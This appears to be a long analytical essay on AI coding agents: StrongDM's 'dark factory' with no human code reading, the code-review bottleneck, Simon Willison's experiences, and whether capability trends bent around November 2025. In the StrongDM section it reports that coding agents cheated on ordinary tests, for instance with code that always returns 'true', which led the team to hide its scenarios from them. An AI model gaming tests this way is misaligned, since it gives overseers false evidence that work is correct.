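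The term "dark factory" comes from manufacturing, where a fully automated factory can run with the lights off because no people work in it. In a dark factory for software, as in vibe coding, nobody reads the code. Unlike vibe coders, its operators hold the software to professional standards and put a lot of effort into checking it by other means.

### An engineer who stops reading the code

Suppose an engineer has asked an agent for 100 small web services. She read the code for each one and never found a mistake, so she doesn't read the code for the 101st. Like a vibe coder, she has neither written nor read that code, but customers depend on the service and she is responsible if it fails.

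In his post of May 6, Willison wrote that vibe coding and agentic engineering had begun to blur in his own work. He had always seen a clear line between them and found this "quite upsetting". He defended himself with a comparison to his time as an engineering manager. If another team gave him a service for resizing images, he would read its documentation, try it on a few images and start using it. He would look at the code only if something went wrong.

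He also saw that the comparison is weak because Claude Code, unlike the other team, has no professional reputation to protect. In the interview that led to the post, Heavybit's *Ep. #9, The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*, he also said that he had learned to trust one version of Claude, but then Anthropic released the next, and he didn't know how long it would take him to trust that one not to make strange mistakes. He still reviews anything related to security, and he thinks it takes years of experience to know what that includes.

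A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 100 services in a row right. If the engineer's agent had that failure rate, about 30 of her next 1,000 services would be faulty. Once she stops reading the code, she will notice only faults with visible effects, such as crashes, and will miss a security hole that nobody has used yet.

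She is still practicing agentic engineering in the sense that she is responsible for the result. But she has stopped reading the code and hasn't replaced that step with anything, whereas the people who run a dark factory try to.

### StrongDM's dark factory

The best-documented dark factory belongs to StrongDM, the security company whose team Willison visited in October 2025. Its software controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains how he, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan started the team on July 14, 2025. In its first hour they wrote a charter that banned writing code by hand. The factory works like this:

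1. People decide what the software should do, which situations it has to handle and what limits it must respect.
2. Agents write the code. The team first relied on ordinary tests, but agents cheated on them. A program that always returns "true", for example, will pass a narrow test without doing the job.
3. The team therefore describes what a user would do from start to finish, in what it calls scenarios. It often stores these outside the codebase, so that the agents writing the code can't see them or change them to match their work.
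4. Simulated employees act out the scenarios. Lenny's Newsletter has Willison's description of what he saw: a crowd of them in a simulated Slack channel, asking around the clock for access to Jira and other services.
5. The employees use copies of Slack, Jira, Okta and three Google products, because the real services limit how many requests a customer can make. With the copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.
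6. A language model helps judge the results. The team calculates what share of all the runs would probably satisfy the user, and the agents keep revising the code.

Coding agents built the copies too. According to Willison, the team gave an agent the public documentation for a service's programming interface and had it write a small, self-contained program that imitated the service. Taylor added that the agents aimed for full compatibility with the most popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. If a library written for Slack works with the copy, the copy probably reproduces the features that the library uses.

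In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's essay, one commenter argued that if the copies of the services are wrong, the test results will be wrong. Taylor's method reduces this risk but can't remove it, because the real services keep changing. The same commenter pointed out that testers who behave like ordinary users won't look for security holes unless an engineer tells them to. Willison agrees that software can satisfy the simulated employees and still be insecure.

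The share of satisfactory runs also doesn't show how serious the failures are. If 970 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 97% whether the other 30 displayed a badly formatted error message or gave an unauthorized user access to the payroll system. McCarthy's essay gives no scores, bug counts or security results.

Another commenter objected that the people at StrongDM still do the programmer's job, because they write and maintain the scenarios as carefully as others write code. This seems right. Although nobody reads the code, people still have to specify precisely what they want, and StrongDM itself says that people define the system's purpose and constraints.

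The team has published some of its code, including CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores records of agents' conversations. A programmer on Hacker News looked through it for a few minutes and found several probable bugs, including places where it silently ignores errors. He also disliked its style, which included a single 800-line block. Someone else noticed that the instructions referred to a ready-made package that didn't exist. A member of the team thanked the programmer, promised to set agents to work on the problems, and conceded that human experts could still generally beat the models. Simulated users could easily miss faults like these, though a few minutes' reading is not an audit.

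In February, Willison (2026) called the team's two rules "wildly irresponsible" in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*. He thought they deserved attention for that reason, because a security company ought to know the risks. A former StrongDM customer wrote on Hacker News that he would never recommend its product again. Ordman (2026) reports in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that the security company Delinea has since bought StrongDM. The deal closed on March 5, but a team member said the companies had signed it in January, before the essay came out.

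It is also unclear who inside such a company could be held accountable. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that a dark factory inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. A customer can still sue the company, but no engineer there has checked the code.

### What the factory costs

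McCarthy writes that a team has room for improvement if it hasn't spent at least $1,000 on tokens per engineer that day. At 20 working days a month, that is $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year, for each engineer. On the podcast, Willison said that StrongDM was spending $10,000 a day on the simulated employees, but he added "I think", and when Rachitsky asked again he said "I believe so".

The two figures could both be right, since $10,000 a day is about $3,300 per person for a team of three, and McCarthy's figure is a minimum. But neither is a record of what StrongDM spent, because Willison was speaking from memory and McCarthy's figure is a target.

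Willison finds the approach far less interesting at $20,000 a month, because few products earn enough to cover it. His own Claude subscription costs $200 a month, but he doesn't run simulated testers all day. Pike warns in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* against taking the AI companies' experience as a guide. OpenAI has written that letting agents explore ideas costs it "near zero", but its staff don't have to pay for tokens.

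### Where the work piles up now

Willison said in April that engineers used to need about three weeks to build a feature from a specification, and that it might now take three hours. He thinks the slowest steps are now deciding what to build and finding out whether it was a good idea. He often builds three prototypes of a feature instead of one. He isn't sure how to choose among them, but expects to need traditional usability testing, in which someone watches a real person try the software.

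Design may change for the same reason. Willison cites a talk by Jenny Wen, a design leader at Anthropic, who said that companies design carefully because it would be a catastrophe if engineers spent three months building the wrong thing. If building takes much less time, designers can take more risks.

In most companies, the clearest evidence of a new bottleneck is in code review. Willison asks what breaks when a programmer goes from writing 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. If a colleague can review 400 lines an hour, reviewing a day's work would go from taking half an hour to taking five hours.

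Several companies have seen something similar, though less extreme. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta, where the amount of code in each change grew by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code to review per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% worked in organizations that had agents review their own code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people worry about reviewing code. But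 *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) finds support for the same concern in a study by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who had records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026.

Using AI to review code may not help developers keep up with reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Developers who used AI for reviews did not report less trouble keeping up. This is only a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try AI. Reviewers also complained that some authors did not take responsibility for code they had written with AI. Developers found it more useful when the company gave people time for reviews, when authors checked more of their own code, and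 when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

Willison and these studies may be describing the same change. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to reject weak ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, so weak ideas reach reviewers. Murphy-Hill likewise finds that reviewers have to think more about a change's design and purpose. A reviewer who asks whether a feature should exist is deciding what to build, but later in the process. Willison works mostly alone and reviews less than he used to, so he notices the work of deciding what to build and testing it more than the review queue.

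### Estimates from experience

Programmers constantly estimate how long a job will take, and often decide against it because it would take too long. Willison says he can no longer rely on his 25 years of experience at making these estimates. He might dismiss a problem because he guesses it will take two weeks, when an agent could now solve it in 20 minutes. Most of the two weeks would have gone on tedious coding that the agent handles.

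Willison tries tasks that he expects the agent to fail. If he spends 20 minutes on each of five two-week jobs and the agent manages only one, he has used 100 minutes to save two weeks. When an attempt fails, he keeps the task and tries it on later models. This suits someone who chooses his own projects and can quickly tell whether the result works. It is less helpful to a manager who has to promise a customer a date, because a job that might take 20 minutes or two weeks is harder to plan than one that reliably takes three weeks.

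But his experience still helps him make estimates. On the same podcast, he said he can recognize when an agent will find and fix a bug from a one-sentence request. Writing code is only part of a typical project, and the old estimates should remain more accurate for the rest, at least until agents speed that up too.

The evidence that estimates have become worse is mostly Willison's own account. METR's first experiment is another reason to believe him, because the developers misjudged how AI had affected their speed even after finishing the work. But METR didn't compare their estimates with ones they would have made before AI.

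### Tests and documentation no longer show care

A programmer choosing open-source software usually can't read all of it, so Willison used to look for a long history of changes, a clear introduction and thorough tests. An author who had done all that had probably been careful with the rest. Now it takes him half an hour to produce a project with 100 commits, beautiful documentation and tests for every line. Such a project looks the same as one that took months, and he can't tell whether it is as good, even when it is his own.

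Willison now looks for evidence that people have used a piece of software. He would rather have something vibe-coded that its author has used every day for two weeks than something polished that nobody has tried. He labels many of his own new projects "alpha", which he says usually means he hasn't used them yet. He thinks large companies similarly won't want a new customer-management system until at least two other giant companies have relied on it for six months.

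In a small example of the problem, StrongDM's instructions looked complete until somebody tried to follow them and found a package missing. The problem is worse for open-source maintainers, who receive well-formatted reports of security holes that don't exist. Willison said in February that junk contributions had become so common that some people wanted GitHub to let them turn off pull requests.

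Tests can still catch bugs, but they no longer show that the author took trouble over the program. Willison used to hate writing tests before the code, because it was tedious and slowed him down. Now he has agents do it in every session, and finds that the code is much more likely to work. He considers tests "effectively free" and no longer optional.

### Worn out by 11 a.m.

Willison said in April that he could run four agents on four problems at once, and that by about 11 a.m. he was "wiped out for the day". In February he had described working on three projects at once and lasting two hours. If each agent needs attention every ten minutes, a programmer with three agents has to make 18 decisions an hour, switching projects each time. A programmer with one agent has to make six, with a break between them.

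In 2025, Willison thought it ludicrous to run several agents at once, because he couldn't have reviewed all their work. He now does it partly for quick experiments whose code he may throw away. This exhausting way of working became possible in part because he was reading less code.

Willison has talked to many people who are losing sleep because their agents could be working. Some stay up to start a few more jobs and wake at four in the morning. He sees "an element of gambling and addiction" in this. In April he hoped it was a novelty that would wear off, but in November he told Rachitsky that he had "AI mania" and couldn't put the AI down. By this he means getting carried away with building things one doesn't need.

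Most programmers may not feel this way. The evidence comes from Willison and people he knows, who are unusually keen on agents. Even among the METR staff whose sessions METR analyzed in January, only one person averaged more than two main agents at a time. Willison also says he enjoys the work enormously and has more free time. He used to need two to four uninterrupted hours to write code, but now he can give an agent its next instruction while cooking dinner or walking the dog.

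Employers may be partly responsible for burnout. Willison thinks that people whose company expects five times as much from them will burn out, and that good managers will prevent this. He also sees a benefit in the limit on how much one engineer can supervise, because if one engineer can't supervise a thousand projects, companies will still need plenty of engineers.

### Beginners, experts and the people in between

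Willison was reporting a theory from a meeting of engineering executives when he said that mid-career engineers are in the most trouble. The consultancy Thoughtworks held the meeting in early 2026. The executives thought that experienced engineers benefit because AI amplifies what they already know, and that beginners benefit because it helps them settle in. An intern who used to need a month to become useful now needs a week. Mid-career engineers have already settled in but don't yet have an expert's knowledge for AI to amplify.

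As evidence, Willison mentioned that Cloudflare and Shopify had each planned to hire 1,000 interns during 2025. But most of that year came before the November models, and a company can take on many interns while offering fewer permanent jobs to beginners. The executives based their theory on impressions rather than hiring records.

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, novices succeeded only about half as often as intermediate users and experts, who did similarly well. If the same pattern held across careers, mid-career engineers would benefit from agents nearly as much as senior ones, and beginners would be more exposed than either. However, the study measured how well people knew the specific task, and a senior engineer can be a novice at some tasks.

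It is also unclear how beginners will become experts. Hutchison (2026), in *The Questions Are the Job*, describes a call in September with a student who had just finished an internship at Google and wanted to know what he was supposed to get good at, now that agents write the code and other software hides the systems that run it. If interns become useful in a week because they no longer have to understand how things work, that may hurt them later. However, Chauhan joined StrongDM's three-person team straight out of college, so at least one beginner is working with the newest methods.

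Willison advised people in the middle to use AI to learn new things and take on more ambitious projects. He had released three projects in two weeks in Go, a programming language he doesn't write fluently but reads well enough to check the code.

### How the April predictions turned out

In April, Rachitsky asked when AI would write all the code for half of the world's engineers. Willison changed "all" to 95% and said it could happen by the end of 2026. He graded this and other predictions in the November episode of *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026).

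| What he said in April | His verdict in November |
|---|---|
| Half of engineers could have AI write 95% of their code by the end of 2026 | "we're there, at least among the engineers I can observe" |
| Mid-career engineers are probably in the most trouble | Not sure, and it may be juniors instead |
| The kākāpō, a rare New Zealand parrot, will have an outstanding breeding season | "spectacular" |

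The first verdict covers far fewer engineers than the prediction did. Rachitsky had asked about engineers worldwide, and Willison warned at the time that attitudes differed between countries, with Europeans generally more skeptical than Americans. The engineers Willison can observe are mostly those who write about their work, publish their code or go to the same conferences he does.

The change does seem to have been fast within that group. In the spring, Willison told Heavybit that many of his peers said agents wrote 70% or 80% of their code. *Coding Is Solved. Now What?* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny had not edited a line by hand since November 2025, although Cherny created Claude Code and is hardly a typical user. Public records suggest a lower figure for programmers in general. About a third of the public pull requests that Amplifying sampled in September were marked as written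 by agents. That count misses code that people wrote with an agent but submitted under their own names, so it can neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

Willison told Rachitsky that engineers still have to know what is possible, what is worth building, which compromises to accept and how to make software fast and secure. Only typing out the code is "sort of fading away", and he acknowledged that this was the best part of the job for many people. He has trouble imagining someone without technical knowledge making software good enough for other people to use.

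### Are programmers a bellwether?

Willison thinks other information workers should watch what happens to software engineers, because "it came for us first". Programmers already have to work out what their careers look like and how a team should operate when the task that used to take the most time no longer does.

Willison's explanation for why programmers came first is that an agent can test its code by running it, but has no such test for an essay or a lawsuit. This difference is also the main objection to the comparison. In a *New York Times Magazine* article that Willison (2026) links to, he says that "programmers have it easy" for this reason. He calls it an open question how many other professions could use agents that check their own work in a loop.

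Willison uses lawyers as a cautionary example. By April, a database of court cases in which AI had invented material had 1,228 entries. An invented precedent is one of the easier mistakes to catch, because anyone can look up whether the case exists, but many of these lawyers evidently didn't check. An agent could check this automatically, much as it runs a test. It couldn't test whether an argument will persuade a judge, and a lawyer can't file many versions of the same lawsuit to see which one wins.

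Editors can also check only some of their work. They can compare a quotation with a recording, but no test can show whether an article is fair or worth reading. Willison thinks journalists may be better prepared than people in most professions, because they are used to sources lying to them and know how to compare what sources say. But they do this checking themselves, so they would save less time than a programmer whose agent runs the tests.

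Programmers can check only part of their work by running it. A program that runs well may still have a security hole or be hard to maintain in five years. Programmers have had to rely on judgment for these things, as lawyers and editors do for most of their work.

Other professions could therefore see some of the same effects without the same gains. Agents may never become as reliable at legal work as at coding, but they can already write a long, polished memo in minutes. A senior lawyer would have more to read, and could no longer take a junior colleague's careful formatting and full footnotes as a sign that the junior had read the cases.

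## One inflection point or several

By November 2026, Willison no longer thought that the change a year earlier was unique. In a keynote at the AI Engineer Code Summit and then in his anniversary post, he argued that language models and coding agents had passed three inflection points in twelve months. If he is right, November 2025 may not have been the most important inflection point.

### Brute force and a mysterious beep

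Willison puts the November models first on his list of inflection points and places the next one in June and July 2026, with what he calls "Fable class" models. He writes that these models "can solve your problem with brute force" if someone defines a goal and provides the necessary tools. The name comes from Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that blocked security work. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but said it was too dangerous to release because it could find security holes and work out how to exploit them. Fable 5 came out in June, but US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it three days later. It returned on July 1.

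Willison's example from June is a display glitch in Safari. Such bugs are awkward for an agent because the code may run without an error while the page looks wrong. Fable 5 had no ready-made tests like those GPT-5.2 used for the translation in December 2025, so it wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a small logging server on Willison's computer to check its work while fixing the bug.

*Locating the source of a mysterious beep with Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a later example, in which something was beeping at long intervals in a room full of unpacked boxes. Willison had Claude Code set up five devices, including two iPads and a phone, to listen for the beep. Each device keeps the last 60 seconds of sound and reports possible beeps to a central program. That program has one device play a chirp, then collects from every device a clip containing both the beep and the chirp. It uses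 the chirp to line up the clips and compares when the beep reached each device. Sound travels about 34 cm in a millisecond, so an alignment error of a few milliseconds could lead him to the wrong boxes.

The program estimated the position to within about 40 cm. Willison found an old carbon monoxide detector in that pile of boxes, and it needed new batteries.

Claude Opus 5.5 had found a 2007 research paper on the method and written most of the system, and Fable 5.2 took over when it was time to run it. Willison had hoped the devices would calculate their own positions by playing sounds to one another. This went badly, so he marked their approximate positions on a map by hand. He tested the system by clapping in different parts of the room.

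According to *Tracking Down A Mystery Beep* (Papp, 2026), the project mainly shows the benefit of letting an agent sense the physical world. The agent could collect recordings and adjust its approach without Willison having to record anything and pass it on. As in November 2025, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools, and Willison's definition of the class requires both. METR's pilot experiment provides better evidence that the model itself had improved, since people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6.

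### Games that became fun

Willison's third inflection point, in September and October, concerns 3D modeling and game design. In August he had asked Fable 5 for a game about a raccoon heist. The result had 3D graphics and looked like a game, but it played very badly. A version by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was much better, though still dull after 90 seconds. In his talk on September 25, three days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Willison used the two games to reassure the audience that people still had a role.

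He then gave Opus 5.5 a *Command & Conquer*-style strategy game he had been working on and told it to make the game "a LOT more fun". The agent spent 12 hours testing new features and rebalancing the game, and by the next day he thought the boring game had become deeply entertaining. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) lists four games that he built without looking at the code and enjoyed playing. One of them, a spot-the-difference puzzle about trees, needed only one prompt.

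This case is harder to explain than the other two because no test can establish that a game is fun, though an agent can test whether it runs. Twelve hours of playtesting may have partly made up for this, since an agent can use it to find out whether a game is too easy or whether one strategy always wins.

The evidence is also weaker, because Willison judged his own games and admits that he knows little about game design. Several people he met at a conference reported similar experiences. But he thought GPT-6 Astra's sense of fun did not yet match Opus 5.5's, so in October this inflection point depended heavily on one company's model.

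Willison has not decided whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, is a fourth inflection point. If it is, he writes, the key feature is that Fable can build any software a person can imagine and clearly describe. He cites eight releases of his own tools, Datasette and LLM, in three weeks, with fixes for problems he had put off for years. But the changelog dates the first release November 8, the day before Fable 5.2 came out, so the new model may not explain all of this work. He was also writing only 15 days after the launch, and his view of Opus 4.5 took longer than that to form.

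### How steady progress can feel sudden more than once

A list like Willison's has two possible interpretations. Models may have started improving faster in November 2025, or they may be improving steadily and passing one threshold after another, so that people date the big change to when models became able to do the task they care about.

Suppose that agents' time horizon was five hours in November 2025 and doubles every four months, a rate roughly in line with METR's estimates. A programmer whose typical job needs a five-hour horizon would find agents useful that month. Someone who needs ten hours would have to wait until March 2026, and someone who needs 20 hours until July. Each of them could truthfully report a sudden change, although the horizon grew at the same rate throughout.

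If this is what happened, people should give different dates for the change, and a large improvement should pass almost unnoticed when it takes nobody past a threshold that matters to them. Several accounts fit:

- The StrongDM team dated its turning point to 2024, a year before Willison's.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, recall that in January 2026 they tried having AI produce an academic paper, from collecting the data to writing up the results. Hall, a political scientist, declared that AI was coming for the field "like a freight train". By November the task felt almost trivial.
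- neynt (2026), in *waveloop*, describes a music visualizer that Fable 5 made in the two days before it was withdrawn. The writer had daydreamed about it for as long as they could remember.

Paul Ford also finished long-postponed projects with an agent, but half a year before neynt did. In Hall and Myers's tests, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions, so another threshold may still be ahead for their work.

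Some releases made little impression. The research firm SemiAnalysis called Claude Opus 4.7 a small improvement, "not a step change". Its engineers found that models already did most everyday tasks successfully, and their complaints were now mostly about style, design decisions and token use. Opus was already good enough that many of them wanted speed more than further accuracy, and would pay six times as much for answers that came 2.5 times as fast.

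Willison's own list of inflection points also leaves out February 2026, when METR's estimated time horizon rose more with Opus 4.6 than it had with Opus 4.5, though both estimates were very uncertain. If he were choosing only by the size of the jump in ability, February would be a strong candidate.

The holidays and the publicity could explain why so many programmers changed their minds that winter, but so could a real jump in the tools' abilities in November. Distinguishing these explanations requires measurements.

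### Where the measured trends bend

The broadest check is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which uses four measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematical ability, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part.

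Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the others, two straight lines described the trend best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. This puts the acceleration in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Progress on WeirdML stayed on a single line, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only five months of data after November 2025, so it could easily have missed a second, smaller break in the trend.

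The best case for a break in November comes from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer looked at each company's ECI scores separately and found that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of progress did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. The writer suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

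If so, people who used Claude Code would have experienced a real jump around the time of Opus 4.5, even though the best models overall were improving no faster than before. This also fits the evidence that the November claim is stronger for Anthropic's model than for OpenAI's. But there are few data points, and nostalgebraist calls them noisy.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A chart that METR did publish plots Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, on a similar index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with different trend lines and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos, in spring 2026, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The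 break in Anthropic's trend could therefore match Willison's first inflection point or his second, depending on which models one includes and how one draws the trend lines.

### Research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a change that starts almost exactly when Willison's theory would predict. It tested how well 20 models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, the model designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. The study compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power counts as twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

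From 2023 to December 2025, the efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months (1.8-fold growth a year). Since then it has doubled about every three months, which would be 16-fold growth if it continued for a year. The interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so even the slowest rate in that range is a large acceleration.

However, the same experiments show no break when Jaffe and Sherburn instead measure the models' final scores, which have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

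Both results can be true. Suppose that doubling the computing power adds ten points to a score early in a task, but only two points near the expert's level. A model that scores four points higher than another can match the other model's score with 24% less computing power early on, and with 75% less near the expert's level. Steady gains in score can therefore produce rapidly growing gains in efficiency as models approach the experts, which resembles Willison's threshold.

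TasteVal is also only indirect evidence about programming, because Jaffe and Sherburn kept the coding agent fixed so that coding skill would not affect the results. And a break in December would put the November models at the end of the slow period rather than the start of the fast one.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss bends later still. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability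 of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own projects. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

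This acceleration came too late to explain the November models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.1 came before that improvement, so its gains in coding probably came from later stages of training, as Willison has always maintained.

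Something could still have happened in November despite the flat stretch, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that models learn to write code, among other things, in this later stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had capability scores of 127 and 149 despite having about the same loss.

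Researchers also disagree about what the bend in February means. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, around March 2026. In that case, the bend reflects one company catching up. Toby Ord, according to Mowshowitz, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method. OpenAI concedes that the sample of test code is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons across that change.

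Capability indices do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then be much better at predicting text without gaining as much from long reasoning.

| Measure | When progress sped up |
|---|---|
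| ECI, best models from any company | 2024 |
| ECI, Anthropic's models only | Late 2025 |
| WeirdML V2 | No clear change |
| TasteVal, efficiency | December 2025 |
| TasteVal, final score | No clear change |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 |

The changes in trend across these measures are spread over two years, and the two closest to November each have a plausible narrower explanation. If progress in general had sped up in November, more of the measures should have changed at about the same time. Willison's three inflection points are better explained as a series of thresholds that the models crossed, although Anthropic's models may well have started improving faster that winter.

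The two accounts are compatible to that extent, because faster progress brings thresholds closer together. About seven months separate Willison's first two inflection points, and about three months separate the next two. But he named the idea in January 2026 and has had reason to look for more examples since, so the gaps may have shrunk as much because of his closer attention as because of faster progress in the models.

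### Which failures stopped?

O'Shei would probably not count all of these as inflection points, since he reserves the term for capabilities that change how engineers design software or what it costs to run. He gives the example of a multi-step agent that goes from an experimental script to a service whose actions a company can audit. He expects such changes to be rare, because the tools, tests and rules around a model also have to mature. New models come out every few weeks, and a team that treated each one as a turning point would constantly be rewriting its software.

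The beep finder partly meets this standard. At Willison's request, Opus 5.5 designed the system so that an agent could change the code on every listening device while it ran. A human programmer making a few changes by hand would have little need for that. But the design also lets the central program run any code on five other devices. Willison could accept this for an afternoon at home, but a company would have to add the kind of safeguards that O'Shei hopes to remove.

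The standard fits the November claim less well because it is meant for engineers who build a language model into their product, where an unreliable model needs checks for as long as the product exists. Willison's claim is about using an agent to write software that may contain no AI at all. His Python tools can keep the same design whether he or Claude writes the code, but his way of working changed, including how much of the code he read.

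O'Shei suggests looking back over a year and asking "which failures quietly stopped happening", a question that applies to both kinds of work. For November, the closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that people spent a shrinking share of their Claude Code sessions fixing broken code, though newer models may explain part of that. Willison had asked AI companies for a collection of requests that failed before November and succeeded afterwards, which would be much better evidence.
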